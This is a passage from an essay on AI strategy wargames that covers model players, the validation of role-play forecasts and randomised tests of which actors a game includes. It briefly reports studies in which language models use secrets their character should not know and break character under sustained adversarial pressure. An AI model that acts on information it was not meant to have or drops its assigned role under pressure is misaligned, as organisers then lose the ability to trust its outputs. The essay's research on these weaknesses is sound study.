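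These real differences in the models' behaviour don't match the differences between Washington and Beijing. If Gemini plays China and an OpenAI model plays the United States, China will probably look ruthless because of the model playing it. Organisers would have to rotate models through the roles, as they should rotate people. A model's behaviour also depends on its brief. In League and Dawson's article for War on the Rocks, the models kept finding ways out of a crisis until one side received an explicit objective. In the Arctic game, the escalation penalty pushed ChatGPT towards restraint. Organisers therefore can't correct for model players with a simple rule such as "models are too aggressive".

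Language models can also act on secrets that their role shouldn't know, which is a problem in a game like Intelligence Rising that relies on hidden research and private promises. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) tested models whose input included things their character could not have heard or understood. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, used this information in most of their replies, although most of the models could correctly identify what the character perceived. An organiser can avoid much of this by giving each role a separate model and sending it only what that role would see, instead of showing one model the whole state of the world.

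Language models can also slip out of character in long games. *Adversarial Stress Testing of Role-Playing Language Agents using Multi-Agent Evaluation* (2026) put role-playing models under sustained pressure to break character, and most of the critical failures came in the second half of the conversation. A rival team in a wargame applies this kind of pressure because its job is to persuade the other side. A model playing a Chinese minister might gradually revert to being a helpful assistant and sign a treaty in round five, and the after-action report would record a diplomatic breakthrough instead of a role-playing failure.

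Margo Cohen (2026) thinks that using language models as players is a mistake. In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen argues that people bring grudges, favourites and bad memories to a game, and that these make it more like real decision-making in a conflict. Models, in Cohen's view, have too much information and lose it in the wrong ways. Cohen also doubts that a model can be relied on to keep information secret, and expects that models will never play open-ended wargames as experts do.

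The point about human oddity is good, but it supports using human players only if their oddities resemble those of the people they represent. A graduate student's grudge against the facilitator resembles Xi Jinping's view of Washington no more than a model's politeness does. The argument is much stronger for RAND's fourth run, where officials brought their own habits to the kind of job they knew, than for a student group playing the Chinese government.

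Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie object on different grounds. In War on the Rocks, they call it a category error to treat games played entirely by models as wargaming. A human game can show which intelligence a player ignores, or whether a team calms its members down or makes them more aggressive, whereas a game between models produces data about models. By this argument, it wouldn't be enough for models to make exactly the same final decisions as people, because their reasons could be different.

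How much that matters depends on whose decisions the organisers want to study. If they want to know how Norwegian officers would respond to a legal trick, the model playing Russia only has to produce a convincing trick. If they want to know what Russia would do, they have to rely on the model's choices as evidence. According to an article in Defense One (2025), AI is relatively safe in a wargame on a familiar topic, where people can cross-check the results, and most dangerous when both the question and the game are new. The questions in AI strategy wargames are nearly always new. Intelligence Rising has at least been run dozens of times, but a game newly designed around model players would combine a new question with a new game.

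The AI adviser is the one role a language model can play without standing in for a human. AI strategy wargames are often set in a near future where leaders consult AI systems before making important decisions. The CIA (2025) describes a similar arrangement in its own journal. Six human players worked through a Snow Globe game, each with an AI agent that had a set temperament, and the organisers reported that such agents could help intelligence officers with their work. An AI wargame could use the same arrangement to study when a president, still played by a human, overrules the adviser.

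## What validation exists, and how to test an actor list

Whoever plays the roles, organisers need some way to tell whether a game's results hold outside it. Several different checks go under the name of validation:

- Face validity: people who know the real situation find the play realistic.
- Construct validity: the game represents the causes at work in the real situation, so players reach an outcome for roughly the right reasons.
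- Reliability: repeated runs give similar results. Strictly speaking, this is a precondition for prediction and not a kind of validity.
- Predictive validity: what happens in the game matches what happens in reality.

Face validity is the easiest kind of validity to check and proves the least. The attachés who judged ChatGPT's performance as Russia were checking face validity. *Social Irresponsibility in Management* (Armstrong, 1977) cites research in which observers couldn't tell people who were acting hypnotised from people who really were hypnotised. Armstrong counts this in favour of role-play, but it also shows that someone can perform convincingly while in a quite different state of mind from the one they portray.

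Reliability can mislead as well, because rules that push companies into a race will do so in every run.

### Role-play as a forecast

The best evidence of predictive validity comes from research on forecasting, not from AI wargames. Green's *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002) asked people to pick, from a short list, the decision that the parties had made in each of six real conflicts. Some participants used only their judgement, and 21 game theorists applied their expertise. Others, mostly university students, acted out the conflict in groups. In a nurses' pay dispute, for example, two people played managers, two played union negotiators and one played a mediator, whom the others had to accept if they hadn't agreed within 30 minutes. Each group's decision counted as its forecast.

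| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest over government support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| Manufacturer's proposal to a distributor | 33% | 5% | 31% | 75% |
| American football players' pay | 25% | 27% | 29% | 60% |
| Steel company's investment | 33% | 29% | 22% | 59% |
| Drug company facing a ban | 20% | 34% | 84% | 76% |
| Nurses' pay | 33% | 68% | 50% | 82% |
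| Average | 27% | 28% | 37% | 64% |

Game theorists beat role-play only in the drug company case, where all the role-players sat on the same board and wanted roughly the same thing. *Assessing Game Theory* (2002), a comment on the study, notes that in cases where people with conflicting roles interacted, role-play was right 61% of the time and game theorists 28%, no better than chance.

Role-play was still the most accurate method in later work. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) used eight conflicts, five of them from earlier research. Role-play was right 62% of the time, game theorists 31% and students using their own judgement 32%, so the game theorists' small advantage over novices disappeared. *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* adds another method, structured comparison with similar past conflicts, and forecasters using it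 were right 45% of the time.

Acting out a role also seems to produce more accurate forecasts than thinking about it. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2009) tested the common advice to put yourself in the other person's shoes. They asked 27 naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, and 103 undergraduates to think about the parties in nine conflicts and forecast their decisions. The experts were right 31% of the time and the undergraduates 33%, compared with 28% for chance. When groups acted as the parties, accuracy was 60%.

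In a RAND game where no one plays China, officials who discuss how Beijing would respond to an offer are doing something very close to role thinking, and the evidence suggests that their guesses may be little better than chance. A specialist who writes a script for China may do better, with more time and information than Green and Armstrong's students had. But the naval students' results suggest that expertise may not be enough.

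### The cast was already known

None of these studies tested an actor list, because the researchers chose the parties for every group. Someone who knew the conflict had already decided that two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator could represent the nurses' dispute. The 64% therefore shows how well role-play can work when the actor list is about right. Avin and colleagues cite this research to support using role-play for AI, but it can't show which organisations will matter there.

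The conflicts also differed from an AI wargame in ways that made forecasting easier. Participants chose among three to six possible decisions, whereas players in Intelligence Rising can try almost anything. *Assessing Game Theory Role Playing and Unaided Judgment* (2002) concludes that role-playing predicts best when two conflicting parties respond to large changes. AI will bring large changes, but Intelligence Rising has four parties and covers ten years or more, so early errors carry over into later rounds. If a game had an independent 64% chance of getting the decisive choice right in each round, it would get all five rounds right only 11% of the time (0.64⁵).

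Accuracy also varied a lot between conflicts. Role-play was right about the artists' protest in only 29% of attempts, and six conflicts are too few to predict which kinds it will get wrong. Most of the evidence comes from Green, Armstrong and their collaborators, who had long argued for the method. Still, a lead this large over experts and novices is a good reason to prefer a game to a discussion, provided the designer can work out who should be in the game.

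### Past games and what happened next

In a 1965 study that Armstrong describes, participants played Mexico's leader in a disguised version of the events before the United States annexed Texas. They chose a response on a scale from 1, the most peaceful, to 11, the most warlike. Historians thought 1 or 2 would have been best, but only 1% of participants chose either. The real decision, which was disastrous for Mexico, rated about 4 or 5, and 57% of participants chose a response in that range. The game thus predicted a mistake that an analyst looking for Mexico's most sensible option would have missed. One role was enough to study one leader's decision, but not to find out whether Washington would have accepted a peaceful offer.

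Green reports that Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, used role-play to predict how the market would behave after the government split its remaining generating company into three in 1999. Contact's executives played the managers of the generating companies, but they ignored the results because these conflicted so badly with their own beliefs about the market. One of Contact's managers later said that the exercise had correctly predicted what happened and that ignoring it had cost the company. The actor list was fairly easy to draw up, since the market had only a few generators and the government's reform determined who they would be. The story rests on one manager's recollection.

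Wargames rarely become famous unless their predictions come true. The Pentagon's Sigma games of 1964 are famous because bombing failed to make North Vietnam give in, as it later failed to in the war. The Transition Integrity Project's exercises of 2020 are well known because players foresaw a dispute over the US presidential election that could turn violent and last into January. Both had someone play the side that others hoped would back down (Hanoi and the Trump campaign). That role was probably essential, because a script could have made either side concede. But nobody can tell from a single successful cast which of the other roles mattered.

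### The technology tree's record

Intelligence Rising has the best claim of any AI game to have predicted something. Its designers sped up AI progress partly to surprise players and partly for convenience, because a short timeline kept the geopolitical situation familiar. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found, to their chagrin, that the faster pace was more accurate. They had not specifically anticipated ChatGPT, but they had modelled a sharp rise in the popularity of AI products.

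The 2020 online version simplified the tree into two lanes. One covers progress in language and in modelling the world, and the other covers reinforcement learning, where an AI learns from rewards in increasingly complex environments. Developers have since relied heavily on both, so the designers deserve some credit for anticipating the direction of progress as well as its speed.

None of this validates the choice of actors. The designers set the tree's shape and pace before play began, so it would have been just as accurate whichever actors the four teams played. Intelligence Rising shows that a game can predict technology accurately with the wrong actors, since no team played a start-up while its tree was keeping pace with real developments.

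The accurate pace was also partly luck, since the designers chose it for other reasons. And they are judging a tree they designed themselves. They acknowledge that, as both designers and facilitators, they push the game's narratives in particular directions, "both explicitly and implicitly".

The storyline about autonomous weapons, which anticipated Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, is better evidence for the choice of actors. But Google's employees had protested against a Pentagon AI project in 2018, so players may have based the storyline on that earlier dispute. The designers could settle such questions in future by publishing dated forecasts after each game, including which actors will matter, and scoring them later.

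### One drug, two boards

The closest thing to a proper test of an actor list is Armstrong's experiment with the drug company case in Green's table, which was larger than Green's and took place years earlier. In 1969, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) planned to ban Panalba, an antibiotic made by Upjohn. Armstrong gave groups of seven players a description of the case, which said that Panalba was causing 14 to 22 unnecessary deaths a year while competitors sold safer, equally good substitutes at about the same price. The players had 45 minutes to choose one of five responses, ranging from recalling the drug immediately to fighting the ban through the courts and political pressure.

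Almost 2,000 people from ten countries took part, and the versions differed in who sat on the board and what the members believed their duty was:

| Board | Groups | Fought the ban | Recalled the drug immediately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual members, no statement of duty | 57 | 79% | 0% |
| Usual members, with a duty to stockholders | 41 | 76% | 0% |
| Usual members, with a duty to every group that contributes to the firm | 57 | 23% | 12% |
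| Mixed board, including representatives of consumers, employees, suppliers and the public | 59 | 22% | 29% |

The real Upjohn fought the ban, so as forecasts, the games with the usual board were right 79% of the time and those with the mixed board 22%. A random guess among the five options would be right 20% of the time. Both versions used the same drug and options, so changing the actors can apparently turn a good forecast into a useless one.

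But players in the last two versions also received figures for the losses that each option would cause to customers and employees as well as stockholders, so the cast was not the only difference. Fighting the ban, for instance, would cost stockholders $4 million and customers $33.8 million. The figures alone had no such effect. When Armstrong gave them to boards without a statement of duty, the boards were, if anything, slightly more likely to fight. Armstrong concludes that the figures and the change of role worked only in combination.

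The new members also replaced old ones. Three of the usual seven members began with a favourable view of Panalba, but only one of them, a doctor who owned stock, kept a seat on the mixed board. Some of the change may therefore have come from removing the drug's supporters. Among the newcomers, the consumer representative had a reason to oppose the drug, but the employee representative knew that a ban would eliminate about 200 jobs.

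In the third row of the table, a paragraph about the board's duties, together with the figures, reduced the share of groups that fought the ban as much as four new members did. The mixed boards recalled the drug more often, but Armstrong found no statistically significant difference between the two versions. A designer who can't add another team to an AI game might therefore get some of the same effect by telling existing players what an absent group stands to lose and making them responsible for it. That works only if the real decision makers feel responsible too. Upjohn's directors evidently didn't behave as if they were responsible, and a game whose players were told to take that responsibility would have produced a worse forecast.

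The experiment also shows how a game can get a decision right for reasons that may be wrong. *The Case of the Detrimental Drug* (Armstrong, 1980) includes a reply from Upjohn, which denied that it had obeyed its role blindly. The company said it had fought because the FDA was wrong about the drug, which some thirty countries still approved, and that it would do so again. The players fought for a drug that their briefing papers described as deadly and easy to replace. If Upjohn's account is true, the game has predictive validity for this decision but poor construct validity. It would then mislead anyone who wanted to change the outcome, because better evidence of harm might have persuaded the real directors even though it didn't persuade the players.

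Both boards left out the FDA. The usual board was enough to predict that Upjohn would fight, but not how the fight would end. Upjohn lost, and Panalba came off the American market in March 1970.

### Nothing comparable for AI

No published comparison of AI strategy wargames appears to have changed the actors while keeping the scenario the same. RAND's games with different actors also had different crises. The AI Futures Project's Plan A and Optimal China games kept mostly the same actors but changed their goals, and one game of each has been reported.

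The nearest study, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), used language models in a simple race. It extended the two-player experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han to as many as five companies, each of which chooses between safe and unsafe development every round. Unsafe choices did not rise or fall steadily with the number of companies, and the pattern varied between models. Pham and colleagues describe these results as exploratory and don't claim to have measured the effect of adding a competitor.

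Their game also shows why such an effect is hard to isolate. In each round, the companies share a benefit of 4, and those that develop safely pay a cost of 1. Two safe companies therefore gain 1 each (4/2 − 1), but five safe companies lose 0.2 each (4/5 − 1). Adding a fifth company thus adds a rival and also makes safety unprofitable in each round. Similarly, a fifth team in a wargame takes up negotiating time and the facilitator's attention, either of which could change the result whichever actor the team represents.

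### A test for an AI game

Intelligence Rising offers a good question for a first test. Its companies never delayed the final deployment over safety, and no regulator could make both of them wait. The designers could find out whether a regulator with its own player would make cooperation more common:

1. Before the first game, they define cooperation, for example as an agreement to delay deployment that every company keeps until the last round. They also write down what they expect to find.
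2. They prepare two versions in which a regulator has the same powers and information. In one, the facilitator runs the regulator by a written rule. In the other, a player runs it.
3. They keep the number of people equal. In the version without a regulator's player, the extra person joins an existing team.
4. They assign the versions at random within each event, so that every facilitator and every type of audience contributes to both.
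5. Someone who didn't run the games decides from the records whether the companies cooperated, after an assistant has removed any mention of who ran the regulator.

*Thumb on the scale* (2026) is a recent model for this kind of discipline. It tests AI adjudicators on an exercise with seven roles, including a lab, a regulator and the next generation of AI agents. The players' moves follow a fixed script, so no player can react to a ruling. The researchers wrote down their predictions before the first results and scored each one. A test of the actor list needs to keep adjudication as constant as possible and let the players react freely.

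The regulator needs the same powers in both versions. If the designers compared a played regulator with no regulator, they couldn't tell whether the new powers or the new player had made the difference. Adding a third version without a regulator would separate the two effects, but it would require 50% more games.

How many games the test needs depends on the size of the effect. Suppose that teams cooperate in 20% of games when the facilitator runs the regulator (*p*₁) and in 50% when a player does (*p*₂), with an average of 35% (*p̄*). The usual formula for the number of games in each version is

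*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size. The top of the fraction is (1.32 + 0.54)², about 3.46, and the bottom is 0.3², or 0.09. Dividing gives 38.5, so each version needs 39 games.

| Rates of cooperation in the two versions | Games per version | Games in total |
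|---|---|---|
| 22% and 79%, a gap as large as Armstrong's | 11 | 22 |
| 20% and 50% | 39 | 78 |
| 20% and 35% | 138 | 276 |

The formula is an approximation, and a stricter test would need about 45 games per version in the middle case. Adding players to each game doesn't help much, because twelve people in the same game influence each other and so provide only one result. Pham and colleagues treat each race as the unit of analysis for the same reason.

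Running 78 more games of Intelligence Rising would take about seven years at the rate of its first 43. RAND's two-hour format is more promising. At 27 player-hours a run, 78 runs would take about 2,100 player-hours, 50% more than RAND had accumulated by autumn 2025. That is a lot of effort for one question about one role, but it is feasible for an organisation that has since run hundreds of simulations.

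Running the games at conferences could make the test faster. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that 20 to 60 people took part in each of their conference games. If 60 people played at six tables of ten, 13 conferences would provide all 78 games, although each conference would need six facilitators. Giving a whole conference the same version would be a mistake, because tables at one event share an audience and a mood. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between such tables, the designers would need 117 games, one and a half times as many (1 + 5 × 0.1). Using both versions at every conference avoids most of this problem.

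By the same calculation, the existing numbers of runs are too small to settle much. If the designers had split 43 games evenly between two casts, they would have had only a 54% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 50%. With four runs of each version, the number RAND reported for Robot Insurgency, the difference would be statistically significant only if players cooperated in all four games with one cast and in none with the other.

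### Testing the choice of actors against history

A positive result would show that the game's outcome depends on who runs the regulator, but it wouldn't show which version is closer to reality. To test that, designers could combine Armstrong's method with Green's. They would choose a past conflict with a known outcome and have people who don't know that outcome draw up the actor list. Groups would then play the conflict with that list and with others, and the designers would count how often each list reproduced the real outcome.

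OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 would suit such a test. One cast might contain only the board and the dismissed chief executive, while another added the employees and Microsoft. If the chief executive returned much more often in games with the larger cast, that would support including staff and investors in games about AI companies. The designers would have to disguise the case, perhaps as a dispute at a drug company, because most people who attend AI wargames would recognise it. Even in Green's study, one player recognised the steel company, though she didn't remember what it had decided.

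Testing one conflict would prove little, since designers could pick a case that favours their preferred actors. A dozen conflicts, chosen before anyone drew up an actor list, would start to show whether people can tell in advance which actors will matter. Every AI wargame depends on that skill, and the forecasting studies never measured it. The method works only for past conflicts, so it can't cover actors with no precedent, such as an AI that bargains for itself.

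### Cheaper options

Designers who can't run 78 games can still learn something from ten. In 43 earlier games of Intelligence Rising, no team delayed its final deployment. If the chance of a delay were 7% per game, a run like that would happen less than 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably lower. Even at 7%, ten new games would produce three or more delays less than 3% of the time, so seeing that many with a player as the regulator would suggest that the rate had risen. A pilot this small would miss many real effects, though. If the regulator raised the rate to 30%, ten games would produce three or more delays only about 62% of the time. Players' knowledge of AI has also changed since the earlier games and could itself affect the rate, so a pilot with three or more delays should lead to a randomised test before any recommendation.

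Comparing facilitators takes almost no work. The three facilitators of Intelligence Rising ran 20, 19 and 15 games, including some run jointly. After 17 of the games, a facilitator filled in a form that ranked the presence of eleven themes, such as espionage and agreements between states. If one facilitator's games often ended in treaties and another's rarely did, their adjudication would be a likely cause. The comparison can expose an unreliable finding, but it can't support the actor list, because all three facilitators used the same four teams and regularly exchanged lessons.

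Role swaps help to separate the player's effect from the role's. An organiser with two groups could have the people who played China in the first game play the United States in the second, and the reverse. If the same people are cautious about AI in both roles, the caution probably came from them. If China is played cautiously by both groups, the brief, the rules or a shared stereotype is a better explanation. Players learn from the first game, so the groups should start on different sides. In a related check, Green had eight groups in which some of the steel company's roles went to students who seemed to be natural leaders or good with numbers. Five of those groups predicted the real decision, as did five of the nine groups without such matching, so the matching made little visible difference.

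Language models make it practical to run large numbers of games. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports on 3,604 games about Greenland played by eight models, with two arrangements of roles in the original design. At that scale, a designer could test ten possible additions to the cast of an AI strategy game, running 100 games with each and 100 with the original cast. But the Greenland study has no human baseline, so its thousands of games can't show whether people would react to a change of roles in the same way.

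People may well react differently from models because they vary more. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites a review in which most studies found this greater variation. Low variation among models can make the difference between casts look larger or smaller than it would with people. If a model always picks the option it rates slightly higher, a small change in the game may reverse its choice every time or never affect it, while a group of people would shift gradually.

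Models may also misunderstand the game, so Pham and colleagues ask each model 41 short questions about the rules, the payoffs and the current state of the race before they interpret its choices. Models could be good at recalling the rules but poor at tracking the state or calculating what a choice was worth. Changing how a model had to label its answers could also change its later choices, although the game was the same. An organiser could run a similar check in an afternoon by asking a model in round three which team holds which technology and who has promised what to whom. The same questions would be worth asking human players.

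Model players are therefore more useful for screening than for proof. If adding an insurer doesn't change the outcomes across 100 games but adding a smaller state with control over chip equipment changes them a lot, the smaller state is the better candidate for a test with people. If ten additions have no real effect and each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look important (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A null result should not rule an actor out, because the model players may not have produced the moves that would make it matter.

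The cheapest improvement needs no extra games. An after-action report could include a page that states:

- which absent actors could have changed the main finding, and whether the organisers scripted them, reduced them to a number or left them out
- who decided how those actors behaved, and by what rule
- why each one had no player, such as lack of time, lack of a suitable person or a judgement that it had little power
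- in which direction its presence would probably have moved the finding
- what the organisers expected before the first run

For Intelligence Rising's advice on nationalisation, such a page might record that nobody played the company's researchers because the designers wanted only four teams, and that researchers who could resign and start a rival company would probably have made nationalisation less effective. Readers who disagreed could then dispute a specific claim, and the next designer would know which role to add first.
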